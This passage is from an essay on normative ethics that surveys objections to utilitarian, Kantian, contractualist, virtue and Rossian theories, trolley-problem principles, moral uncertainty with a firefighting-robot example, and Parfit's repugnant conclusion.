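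A real sheriff who tried to calculate the consequences might exaggerate the danger of a riot and forget how often frauds come to light. He will do better if his upbringing has given him a horror of framing anybody. Jim will be a better man for hating what he does, even if he ought to do it. Hare thought these reactions suit the world people actually live in but are a poor guide to cases in which all the usual facts are different.

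Hare's reply explains why decent people recoil from the utilitarian verdict but doesn't change it. If the facts are exactly as McCloskey described them, an archangel serving as sheriff would frame the innocent man. Williams also doubted that people can combine the two levels, since someone who regards their own honesty as a device for producing good results may not stay honest when the results look bad. Hare also had no rule for when to stop trusting a principle and start calculating. He thought it depended on how much confidence each person could reasonably have in their own thinking and character.

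### Rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians want to keep happiness as the final standard without approving of the sheriff who frames an innocent man. They hold that an act is right if the best rules permit it, meaning the rules that would produce the most happiness if people generally accepted them. A rule that let officials frame innocent people whenever it seemed useful would terrify the public and invite abuse. Rawls made this point in 1955 with "telishment", an imaginary institution in which officials may arrange the trial of an innocent man if they think it would be in society's interest. He argued that such an institution would be very hard to justify on utilitarian grounds. The best rules therefore forbid the sheriff to frame anyone.

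McCloskey thought rule utilitarianism was no more satisfactory than act utilitarianism. Whether the best rules protect the innocent depends on how people would react to different rules. If a secret and very limited practice of punishing innocent people would increase happiness, which is at least possible, the theory would permit it.

A more general difficulty is that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. Suppose the rule is "never punish the innocent", and that in some rare kind of case, K, punishing an innocent person would do more good than harm. If everyone perfectly followed the amended rule "never punish the innocent, except in cases of kind K", there would be more happiness than if everyone perfectly followed the original, so the amended rule is better. The same reasoning supports an exception for every other kind of case in which breaking the rule would do good. Once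 all these exceptions are added, the rules permit exactly the acts that produce the most happiness, including the sheriff's framing of the man.

A rule utilitarian can stop the amendments by insisting that rules must be simple enough for people to learn. But simple rules will sometimes lead to disaster. Suppose a hostile army will destroy a town unless the sheriff hands over one innocent man for punishment. If the best simple rule has no exceptions, the sheriff has to let the army destroy the town, even though the rule's only purpose was to make people happier. J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, called following a rule in such cases "rule worship", and Julia Driver raises the same worry in an essay that Oxford University Press summarises for students.

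In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker gives a careful reply to the objection that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. He evaluates rules by what would happen if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed them, and he includes the effort of teaching them. Long lists of exceptions are hard to teach, and people trust each other less when they know there are many exceptions. Once these drawbacks are counted, rules with long lists of exceptions are no longer better than simpler ones, so the theory does not collapse. Hooker also adds a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules.

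This is an improvement, and it matches what most people think about the burning town. But someone now has to decide what counts as a disaster. The loss of a whole town clearly counts and one spoiled afternoon clearly doesn't, but the theory was supposed to settle McCloskey's riot, whose ten deaths fall somewhere in between.

### Kant's universal law test

Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles people act on. A maxim usually includes a situation, an act and a purpose, for example "when I need money, I will get it by promising to repay it, although I know I can't". The test's main wording, according to *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2014), is that people should act only on a maxim they can "at the same time will" to become a universal law.

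Korsgaard interprets the test as a practical one, which an act passes if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone used it for that purpose. False promises fail because if everyone who needed money made them, lenders would not believe them and nobody would get money that way. A person who makes a false promise relies on other people not doing the same. Most lies also fail, because they deceive only if people generally tell the truth.

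In a short essay from 1797, Kant discussed a case in which you have hidden a friend from a would-be murderer, who comes to your door and asks where your friend is. Kant held that it would be wrong to lie, even though the truth may get your friend killed. He added that a liar is answerable for whatever follows. If you say your friend has gone out, and he really has slipped out without your knowledge, the murderer may meet him in the street, and you could justly be blamed for his death. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, writes that this essay has done more than any of Kant's other works to put students off his moral theory.

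Korsgaard argues that Kant was wrong about what his own test implies. A murderer who hopes to learn something by asking must assume that you don't know what he is planning. Even if everyone lied to murderers in this situation, the lie would still work, because the murderer wouldn't realise that you know his plan. The maxim of lying to a disguised murderer can therefore be a universal law, so the lie is permissible.

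She traces Kant's strictness to another version of the categorical imperative, the Formula of Humanity, which requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. On her reading, this forbids any act that the other person cannot agree to. Nobody can agree to a lie, because it deceives them only while they don't know it is a lie. So this formula forbids all lies, including lies to murderers. Timmons similarly argues that whether a maxim can be universalised and whether it respects humanity are different properties, even if they are closely connected. If so, Kant's belief that the formulas are equivalent is hard to accept.

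Korsgaard gives the two principles different roles. The Formula of Humanity describes an ideal for daily life among people of good will. When following it would make us tools of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the less demanding universal law test sets the limit on what we may do. Jim's regret also makes sense on this view, because he has had to depart from an ideal he still accepts.

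The theory is attractive, but it has trouble with variations on the original case. Suppose the murderer openly announces what he wants. If everyone lied to such people, he would expect a lie and would not believe it, so Korsgaard's argument no longer applies. She thinks the only option then is to refuse to answer, unless he uses force to extort an answer. But soldiers searching for a hidden family may take silence as a reason to break down the door. She also considers a philanthropist who finds deserving people to give money to by pretending to do a survey. Someone who sees through the pretence could lie to get the money. Korsgaard accepts that her argument can't show this lie to be impermissible, though she thinks there is no good reason to tell it.

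Korsgaard's theory also needs an account of when circumstances are bad enough to suspend the ideal. She models it on Rawls's theory of justice, which lets societies depart from equal liberty only when conditions prevent liberty from being effective. She thinks this standard is more exact than asking whether the consequences would be "very bad", but she grants that nobody can apply it without judgment.

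A further problem, not limited to lying, is that the test's verdict depends on how one describes the act. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule useless unless he stipulated what counts as a relevant description. She thought Kant was so sure about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as "a lie in such-and-such circumstances". "I will lie whenever it suits me" fails the test, while "I will lie to a disguised murderer to save my friend" passes, and the householder may be acting on either while speaking the same words. Anscombe made a similar complaint about Mill, who told people to follow any useful rule that covers an act, because almost any act can fall under several such rules, depending on how one describes it.

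A wrong act can seem to pass Kant's universal law test if its maxim is narrow enough. If everyone adopted the maxim "I will make a false promise to my cousin on the first Tuesday in March", so few people could ever act on it that promises would remain believable. Kantians usually reply that the test is for the maxims people really have, and that nobody has a maxim this specific. That reply may be too generous to people, since those who are about to do something wrong often tell themselves that it is just this once.

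The test also seems to condemn innocent plans. If everyone tried to withdraw all their savings on 15 April, the banks would run out of money, yet there is nothing wrong with planning to withdraw your own. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) argues that the well-known examples of this kind fall into three groups, and that a defender can deal with each by reformulating the maxim or by testing it properly. One method is to add a condition, presumably something like "if the bank can pay", and the paper argues that such additions do not let bad maxims through elsewhere. Even if that is right, a person applying the test has to know which details belong in the maxim, and it is hard to see how they could know this without already having some sense of what matters morally.

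### Scanlon's contractualism

T. M. Scanlon proposed a different test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. To decide whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives, without adding different people's objections together.

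Scanlon illustrated the reason for this restriction with an accident at a television station. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room under equipment that is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would require switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Suppose Jones would lose 100,000 units of happiness from an hour of shocks, and each viewer would lose one from missing fifteen minutes of the match. If more than 100,000 people are watching, utilitarianism implies that Jones should wait. Scanlon thinks we must rescue Jones at once, and his theory explains why. Jones can object to a principle that would leave him in agony, and no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong.

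The same restriction causes trouble when the objections are equally strong. One stranger is stranded on a rock and five on another, the tide is rising, and a lifeboat can reach only one of the rocks. A principle that requires the crew to save the five leaves the lone stranger to drown, so that stranger can object to it. Each of the five can make the same objection to a principle that allows the crew to save the one. No single objection is stronger than any other, and the restriction forbids adding them together, so it seems that the crew may go to either rock. A few philosophers accept this, most famously John Taurek in 1977, but nearly everyone else thinks that the crew should save the five.

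Scanlon replied by starting with one person on each rock, so the crew may save either. Then a second person appears on one of the rocks. If the crew may still choose either rock, the new arrival can complain that the crew is deciding as if they weren't there, although their life matters as much as anyone's. This complaint breaks the tie in favour of saving the larger number. Scanlon thought it respects the restriction because it comes from one person.

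Michael Otsuka objected to Scanlon's reply in 2000. On its own, the new arrival's claim to rescue exactly balances that of the person on the other rock. It decides whom to save only because somebody else is already on the new arrival's rock, and this looks like adding the two claims together. The reply also does not settle what to do when the harms are unequal. Most people would save a life rather than prevent any number of headaches, but they may hesitate between saving one life and preventing a thousand cases of paralysis. Scanlon was willing to say that a lesser harm can count against a greater one if it is serious enough to be relevant to it. He gave no formula for deciding when it is, and he did not think that "reasonably" could be defined in a way that made judgment unnecessary.

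### Virtue ethics

If someone obviously needs help, a utilitarian will point out that helping increases well-being, and a deontologist will cite a moral rule. A virtue ethicist will say that helping would be charitable or benevolent (*Virtue Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). Rosalind Hursthouse turned this approach into a principle about right action. *Virtues for the Imperfect* (Nieswandt and Hlobil, 2018) quotes her as holding that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would do it "characteristically (i.e., acting in character)" in the circumstances.

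Ordinary counterexamples have little effect on this principle, because anyone who thinks it would be wrong to frame the innocent man can add that no virtuous sheriff would do it, and anyone who thinks Jim should shoot can imagine a virtuous Jim shooting. For the same reason, the principle gives little help to people who don't already know what to do. Hursthouse answered that every virtue yields an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "don't do what is cruel". These instructions are useful, but a person whose friend has written a terrible novel may find that honesty and kindness conflict. Hursthouse accepted that resolving such conflicts takes practical wisdom.

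In 2003 Robert Johnson found a counterexample to Hursthouse's principle that does not depend on guessing what a virtuous person would decide. A habitual liar starts writing down every lie as an incentive to stop. Keeping the list seems right, and even admirable. But a fully virtuous person has no habit of lying, and so would never keep such a list. The principle therefore seems to imply that keeping it isn't right.

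Nieswandt and Hlobil discuss other cases with the same structure. Ulysses was right to have himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, but a fully virtuous person would not have needed the rope. Someone with a sweet tooth does well to avoid the ice-cream aisle. Conversely, a virtuous squash player would shake hands with the winner after losing, but a bad-tempered player who can't trust himself to get that close should probably keep away.

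Some virtue ethicists reply that Hursthouse's principle picks out morally excellent acts, which deserve a "tick of approval", and that the liar ought to keep the list even though keeping it isn't excellent in that sense. This protects the principle by changing what it is about, since Johnson was asking which acts people have good reason to do. Others define wrong acts as those a vicious person would do. Nieswandt and Hlobil object that there could be no completely vicious person, because many vices are opposites, and nobody can be both cowardly and rash about the same thing at the same time.

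In *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, McAleer thinks Johnson's argument is better understood as showing that virtue ethics is incomplete, because it can't generate duties of self-improvement. One of his proposals is to keep Hursthouse's principle and call the liar's reform wrong but good to do. Few people will find that easier to believe than Johnson's conclusion. In *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, Tiberius suggests defining right acts by the virtuous person's reasons. The liar can then share those reasons while doing something a virtuous person would never need to do.

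Nieswandt and Hlobil reply that a virtuous person has dispositions they never act on. If such a person became a liar, they would take steps to stop, much as a sober person might be disposed to hand over the car keys if they ever got drunk. Nieswandt and Hlobil hold that an act is right if it could result from good practical reasoning, and that reasoning is good if a society can flourish only with people disposed to reason that way. This gives the intuitive verdict on the liar and on Ulysses. But to apply it to a disputed case, we need to know which ways of reasoning a flourishing society depends on, and people who disagree about the case may well disagree about that too.

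### Ross's list of duties

W. D. Ross's theory has no master principle. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, repay kindness, distribute happiness according to merit, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. He called these prima facie duties, and each works as a contributory principle. For Ross, an act is right if it has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness of all the acts open to the person.

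Ross defended the list with a case that utilitarians get wrong. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Utilitarianism implies you should break the promise. Ross thought it obvious that so small a gain would not justify breaking it, because a promise matters for its own sake. But he also thought a person should break a trivial appointment to help the victims of an accident.

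The theory has no ranking that covers both cases. If promises always came before helping others, Malory would have to take Chris shopping while Sam was having a heart attack. If helping others always came first, the one extra unit would justify breaking the promise. Ross held that the duty not to harm people is normally stricter than the duty to help them, which makes it wrong for the sheriff to frame the man if the riot would kill only two or three people. But this doesn't settle whether he may frame the man to save a thousand. For such cases Ross borrowed Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception.

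He replied to the charge of untidiness that a theory should be true to the facts before it is simple. The list also addresses one of Williams's worries about utilitarianism. Even if Jim is right to shoot, he breaks a real duty to the man he kills, so it makes sense for him to feel regret and to think he owes the man's family something.

But critics can hardly refute Ross by describing a conflict between duties, because his theory is compatible with almost any answer. Two people can accept his whole list of duties and still disagree about the sheriff, and the list doesn't show which of them has weighed the duties correctly. Critics have to attack the list itself, for example with the case of someone who promises not to keep their next three promises.

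### Definite verdicts and the need for judgment

Classical utilitarianism and an absolute ban on lying are easy to test because applying them takes so few facts. Anyone can work out what they imply about a case that Bentham or Kant never considered, and sooner or later someone finds a case where the answer is appalling. Many replies avoid the bad answer by adding a term such as "disaster", "relevant" or "reasonable", but people then need moral judgment to decide where the term applies, as they do from the start in Ross's and Hursthouse's theories.

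This pattern does not prove that every precise theory must be wrong. A utilitarian can keep a precise theory by accepting its verdict about the sheriff. The theories that rely on judgment also do so to different degrees. Hooker's rules settle most everyday questions and leave only borderline disasters to judgment, whereas Ross's list leaves nearly every serious conflict to the person who faces it.

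| Theory | Troubling case | Reply | What the reply costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Framing an innocent man to stop a riot | Hare: real people should follow firm principles | Framing him is still right if the facts are as described |
| Utilitarianism | Feeding everything to a utility monster | Well-being has an upper limit | The limit needs an independent defence |
| Classical utilitarianism | Plugging into the experience machine | Well-being is more than happiness | Someone has to compare different goods |
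| Rule utilitarianism | Obeying a rule while a town burns | Hooker: add a rule to prevent disasters | Someone has to judge what counts as a disaster |
| Kant's universal law test | Telling a murderer the truth | Korsgaard: the lie passes the test, and ideals bend in the face of evil | Fails if the murderer announces himself; needs judgment about when ideals bend |
| Scanlon's contractualism | One life against five | An extra person breaks the tie | Seems to add up claims after all |
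| Virtue ethics | The liar who keeps a list of lies | Nieswandt and Hlobil: virtuous people have dispositions they never use | Someone has to judge which reasoning a flourishing society needs |
| Ross's list | Two serious duties in conflict | No true ranking exists | The theory gives no overall verdict |

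## Repairing a principle case by case

A theorist who wants to avoid both appalling verdicts and vague terms such as "disaster" can keep the principle precise and amend it whenever a case refutes it. Philosophers have done this most persistently with a question that Transplant raises. If a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, when may anyone kill one person to save more? Since 1967, they have tested their answers on imaginary accidents involving runaway trolleys.

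### Foot: intentions and duties

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two people who can each save five lives, but only if one other person dies. The driver of a runaway tram can steer it off a track where five men are working and onto a track with only one. A judge, like McCloskey's sheriff, can stop rioters from killing five people only by framing an innocent man. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled by the idea of framing anyone.

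The doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists used, offers an explanation. It holds that people may sometimes knowingly cause a harm that it would be wrong to intend, whether as an end or as a means. The judge needs the innocent man to die, so if the hanging fails, he must kill the man another way. The driver doesn't need anyone to die, and would be glad if the workman survived by finding a foothold at the side of the tunnel.

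In Foot's counterexample, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. This death would be of no use to the doctors, so they wouldn't intend it any more than the driver intends to kill the workman. Yet making the gas seems wrong, and the doctrine doesn't explain why it differs from steering the tram.

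She replaced the doctrine with a distinction between negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and positive duties to help them. Like Ross, she thought negative duties were generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the doctors would have to injure one person in order to help others, which is much harder to justify. The distinction also explains why a hospital may give a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it, since the hospital is only choosing whom to help.

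### Thomson: the bystander, the loop and the footbridge

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) found a case that Foot's distinction gets wrong. A trolley's driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing next to a switch. If the bystander does nothing, they let five people die but kill nobody. If they throw the switch, they kill one person. Foot's distinction therefore seems to forbid throwing the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may do so.

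Perhaps killing one person to save five is wrong when it uses the victim as a mere means, as Kant's Formula of Humanity suggests. Thomson proposed that someone uses one person to save five only if they could not have saved the five had that person vanished beforehand. The surgeon in Transplant could not save the five without the healthy patient, but the bystander could still save the five if the workman on the side track were gone.

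In Thomson's Loop case, the side track curves back to the main line, so a diverted trolley would reach the five from the other direction if it didn't first hit a man heavy enough to stop it. If he vanished, the five would die, so by Thomson's test the bystander uses him. Some people are more uncomfortable with this case, but she couldn't believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. If she was right, the ban on using people can't explain why the surgeon must not operate.

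Thomson's own solution had two conditions: the bystander saves the five by redirecting what threatens them to one person, and the means of doing so don't themselves infringe that person's rights. The first condition rules out making the gas, because its fumes didn't threaten the five. She thought it would be permissible to deflect lethal fumes towards one patient if they were already drifting towards five.

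The second condition deals with a case now known as Footbridge, in which someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a fat man off a bridge into its path. The trolley would then threaten him instead of the five, so the first condition holds. But pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, while turning a trolley onto a track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

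This solution also needed repairs. Suppose the man is leaning on a handrail, and wobbling it will make him fall. Nobody has a right that others leave the handrail alone, so the second condition seems to allow wobbling it. Thomson answered that the "means" cover everything the person has to achieve by wobbling the rail, including toppling the man. Or suppose the bystander can work the switch only with a nail file that belongs to the workman. Taking it infringes one of his rights, but people told her they thought it clearly permissible. She therefore considered counting only particularly stringent rights, which leaves open how stringent a right has to be. She also admitted that it wasn't clear to her why redirecting a threat should be specially exempt.

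### Kamm: how the harm comes about

Kamm (2013), in *How Was the Trolley Turned?*, argues that killing one person to save five can be permissible even without redirecting an existing threat. In one of her cases, five people are sitting on a turntable, and a bystander can swing them out of the trolley's way. Their arrival on the other side starts a rockslide that kills someone. The rocks never threatened the five, but Kamm thinks it is permissible to move the five people.

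Her Principle of Permissible Harm depends instead on how the harm is connected to the good. Roughly, it allows harming some people to save more if the harm results from the greater good itself, or from something that amounts to part of that good. It forbids harm that comes directly from a mere means to the good, and it forbids using a mere means to cause a harm that will in turn produce the good.

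On the turntable, the five are already safe when their weight starts the rockslide. In the original trolley case, the five's being free of the trolley consists in its moving away, rather than being caused by it. The moving away therefore amounts to part of the good, and it leads to the death on the side track. A bomb that blew the trolley off the rails would be only a cause of their safety, so the principle forbids setting it off if a fragment would kill a bystander. It also forbids toppling the man from the footbridge.

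Loop is harder, because the five survive only if the trolley hits the man. Kamm points out that turning the trolley frees the five from every threat they already faced. The danger that it will come round the loop and hit them is new, and the man's body only prevents that danger from undoing what the bystander has achieved. So the principle may permit turning the trolley, but it would not permit giving it an extra push to make sure it hits the man.

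Kamm tests this explanation by adding a tractor that is also about to run over the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will hit a man whose body will stop the tractor. The principle forbids this because turning the trolley does not yet free the five from the tractor, which threatened them from the start. In a second version, the trolley presses a switch as it turns, and the switch stops the tractor. The man on the side track still dies, though his death is no longer useful to anyone. Kamm thinks it is permissible to turn the trolley in this version, but her principle still forbids it because the five are in the tractor's path when the trolley turns away.

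Another case suggests that the principle also permits too much. A trolley is heading for eight people, and a bystander can turn it in one of two directions. In one direction it will kill one person, and in the other it will disconnect a life-support machine that the bystander owns and is lending to five patients. Kamm thinks the bystander should disconnect the machine, although more people would survive if the trolley killed the one. She suggests adding the condition that someone would have a complaint if the greater good did not come about. The five patients would have no complaint, because they have no right to keep using the machine.

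Kamm presents all of this as unfinished. She describes a method in which philosophers propose a principle, imagine cases that refute it, revise it and start again. She also warns her audience that even her many cases "will not be enough".

### Thomson changes her mind

In 2008 Thomson withdrew her judgment about the bystander. Her argument, as Oxford University Press summarises it for students, gives the bystander a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto themselves. It would be admirable to die for the five, but nobody is morally required to. If the bystander turns the trolley onto the workman instead, they make someone else die for their good deed, which Thomson thought unacceptable. She concluded that turning it onto the workman must also be unacceptable when the third option is missing, so the bystander should let the five die and there is no trolley problem.

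In a companion lecture, *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm objects that adding an option can change what is permissible. You may kill a murderer if that is the only way to stop him, but not if you could stop him by shooting him in the leg. She also denies that it is always wrong to impose a loss on someone that you would refuse to bear yourself. If you have a spare life preserver, you may throw it to five drowning people and let another person drown, even though you may refuse to give up your own to save five. Thomson could answer that the life preserver case involves letting someone die, whereas the bystander kills. But then her argument depends on the difference between killing and letting die, and the bystander case was supposed to show that this difference is not decisive.

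Thomson also argued that the workman has not consented to die. Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, replies that most people already knew this and still thought it worse to let five people die. Also, if the workman's lack of consent were enough to make turning the trolley wrong, Thomson would not have needed the third option. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* likewise argues that her new position is illuminating but mistaken.

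Even if Thomson was right to change her mind about the bystander, Foot's distinction still faces a counterexample. Kamm describes a driver who can avoid killing the five only by pressing a button that topples a man into the trolley's path. The driver has to choose between killing five and killing one, so Foot's distinction implies that he should press the button. Kamm thinks pressing it is as wrong as pushing the man from the bridge.

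Peter Unger had already found that extra options affect people's judgments. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), he described a heavy man on roller skates whom a bystander could send into a trolley's path by remote control. Most people he asked thought this was wrong when the only alternative was to let six people die. Unger then added the options of diverting the trolley towards three people or switching a second, lighter trolley into its path, which would kill the two passengers on board. Most people then approved of using the skater, because only one person would die.

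Unger's polling was informal, but the result is a problem for anyone trying to fit a principle to people's judgments. The skater would die in the same way and for the same purpose in both versions, so a principle based only on how his death is connected to the rescue can't match both reactions. Unger trusted the reaction to the longer list of options and thought the other was a distortion. Someone who trusts the reaction to the shorter list will end up with a different principle.

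### The danger of fitting every case

A scientist who fits a curve to measurements faces a similar problem. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is *y* = 2*x*, but each measurement of *y* is off by 1, alternately too high and too low. For *x* = 1 to 5, the readings are 3, 3, 7, 7 and 11. The best straight line misses every reading, but for *x* = 6 it predicts 12.2, close to the true value of 12. A more complicated curve, a fourth-degree polynomial, passes through all five readings but predicts 43 for *x* = 6.

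The complicated curve does badly because it fits the errors as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. In ethics, the readings are judgments about cases, and some of them are probably mistaken. A principle that matches every judgment will match the mistakes too, and may then lead to bad verdicts on new cases. If Thomson was right in 2008, her earlier judgment about the bystander was one of these mistakes, and philosophers spent more than twenty years building principles around it. Kamm's data are also weak because many of the judgments about the more unusual cases come only from her.

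The failures don't prove that the principles were overfitted, because philosophers look for the cases most likely to refute a principle. Scientists usually test a curve on new data that wasn't selected to refute it. A principle might fail on the tractor cases and still be a good guide in nearly every situation that people actually face.

Repair also makes a principle harder to explain. "You would be killing him for his organs" is a reason almost anyone can understand. It is much harder to see why it should matter to a victim whether the thing that killed him caused the others' safety or was part of that safety. Kamm accepts that a principle which fits the cases must also reflect something morally important. She suggests that in permissible cases one person takes the place of others as the victim, while in impermissible cases that person is subordinated to them. This would be a good explanation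 if people could recognise subordination without first deciding whether the act was wrong.

One reply is that morality may be complicated. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few of them can state the rule they are following, and a linguist's full account would be long. That doesn't mean there is no rule. Kamm similarly allows that people's judgments may depend on principles they could not state. On this view, a complicated principle is objectionable only if its complications don't help explain any cases beyond those that prompted them. Thomson's condition about redirecting threats has some of this wider use, since it applies to drifting fumes as well as to trolleys.

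The failure of one repair doesn't show that every repair will fail, since a better principle may be available. Kamm's work still uses Foot's gas case, so philosophers learn something from the failures. But if they were getting close to the right principle, we might expect the amendments to become smaller and agreement to grow. Kamm's amendments in 2013 were still substantial, and she and Thomson disagreed about whether a bystander may turn the trolley at all. This is some evidence against a compact solution, but far from proof.

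### Combining theories

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss a different approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Someone who can't decide between moral theories can give each one a weight, called a credence, that reflects their confidence in it. They score each available act under each theory, multiply each score by that theory's credence, add up the results for each act and choose the act with the highest total.

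Suppose someone considering Transplant is 70% confident in utilitarianism and 30% confident in a theory that forbids killing. Killing the patient scores 4 under utilitarianism, for the four extra lives, and −20 under the other theory. Sparing the patient scores 0 under both. The total for killing is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −3.2, so the surgeon should spare the patient. If the killing would produce a net gain of 1,000 lives, the total would be 700 − 6 = 694, and the surgeon should kill. Many people judge such cases roughly this way, and the method produces these judgments without anyone having to define a disaster.

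But somebody has to decide that breaking the prohibition is as bad as losing twenty lives, and neither theory provides that comparison. If the second theory scored the killing at −1,000,000, it would outweigh the four lives even for someone only 1% confident in it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) study how AI systems could combine different people's moral views. They argue that the weight given to each view should depend on the situation. A theory that relies on predicting consequences deserves less weight when there is no time to predict them properly, and one that relies on fixed rules deserves less when the rule-makers did not anticipate the situation, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park that bans vehicles.

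Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The robot can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot weights act utilitarianism at 0.6 and a two-level theory like Hare's, in which one follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't, at 0.4. The left room scores higher under both theories: 1 to 0 under act utilitarianism and 4 to 3 under the two-level theory.

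The robot has very little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any evaluation that relies on calculation by 0.1. For the left room, this reduces both theories' weights, to 0.06 and 0.04, which they then scale to 0.6 and 0.4 so that the total is 1. For the right room, it reduces only act utilitarianism's weight, because the two-level theory has a simple rule about saving lives. The weights there become 0.06 and 0.4, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after scaling.

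| Method | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Weights adjusted for context | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 | 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 ≈ 2.61 |

With the adjusted weights, the robot goes to the right room, although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one act above another whenever every theory does. The violation is possible only when the weights differ from act to act. Here, the right room gets most of its score from the theory that scores both rooms highly.

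Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university with two departments. The first admits 80% of women and 70% of men, and the second admits 20% of women and 10% of men. If 80 of the men but only 20 of the women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the university will admit 58 men and 32 women, although women have the higher admission rate in both departments. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation reveals the limits of methods that ignore context and is not a real problem.

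The comparison may support the opposite conclusion. To find out whether the departments favour men, one should look at each department separately, because the combined figures mislead. By the same reasoning, the robot should perhaps trust the theory-by-theory comparison, which favours the left room. The reversal also depends on where each theory's zero is set. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the left room still scores higher on that theory by the same margin, but the adjusted totals become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right. With fixed weights, adding 3 to both scores would raise both totals equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

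Szabo and Modgil also consider adjusting the weights by taking the smaller of the original weight and the reliability figure instead of multiplying them. In the same example, this gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the left room and 0.2 and 0.8 for the right. The totals are then 2.5 and 2.4, so the robot goes to the left room after all. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people do or should adjust their confidence in either way.

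## Moral judgments that no consistent theory can satisfy together

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Several judgments that most people find obvious in this field contradict one another, so no consistent theory can match them all, however complicated it is. Philosophers who keep repairing a principle in the hope of fitting all their considered judgments therefore seem to be mistaken here.

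### Parfit's mere addition argument

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose we can measure how well a whole life goes, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it and 100 for an excellent one. Compare three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
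| A+ | 1,000 people at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 people at 65 | 130,000 | 65 |

A+ contains everyone in A, as well off as before, and 1,000 extra people on an island the others have never heard of. The islanders' lives are worth living and their existence harms nobody, so A+ seems no worse than A. Philosophers call this kind of change mere addition.

B has the same number of people as A+, but its total and average well-being are higher and everyone is equally well off. B therefore seems better than A+.

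A is therefore not better than B. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+, and that contradicts the judgment about mere addition. If we also assume that, for any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good, then B must be better than A.

Many people could accept that, but the argument can be repeated from B. We can add 2,000 people at a welfare level of 13 and then bring all 4,000 to 42.25. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone at 65% of the previous welfare level. After ten rounds there are 1,024,000 people at about 1.3, and the same reasoning implies that this population is better than A.

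Parfit called the general result the repugnant conclusion. It states that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger possible population would be better, other things equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, follows Parfit in suggesting that people with such lives might work on an assembly line, eat potatoes and listen to Muzak.

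Classical utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion directly, because total welfare rises by 30% in every round. But Parfit's argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, so someone who rejects utilitarianism because of the repugnant conclusion still has to say which step of the argument is wrong.

The argument also works without many small steps. In *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, Stewart credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with a more direct version. It adds 999,000 people at 1 to the original 1,000, then compares the result with a million people at 1.2. The total rises from 1,099,000 to 1,200,000, the average rises too, and the inequality disappears. This takes us from excellent lives to lives barely worth living in one round, but it is perhaps less persuasive, because 1,000 people lose nearly everything so that the rest can gain 0.2 each.

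A psychological theory could still predict all of these judgments, because a theory can describe inconsistent opinions without being inconsistent itself. But no theory of which outcomes are better can be consistent with all of them, so if any such theory is true, at least one of the judgments is false. People can restore consistency by revising a judgment to reach reflective equilibrium, but they disagree about which one to revise.

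### The price of each way out

Ng proposed a theory that gives up mere addition. It multiplies a population's average welfare by a number that grows more slowly with each person added. If each extra person counts for 90% as much as the one before, this number is 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three, and it never reaches 10. A population with an average welfare of 1.3 is therefore always worth less than 13, while the 1,000 people in A are worth almost 1,000.

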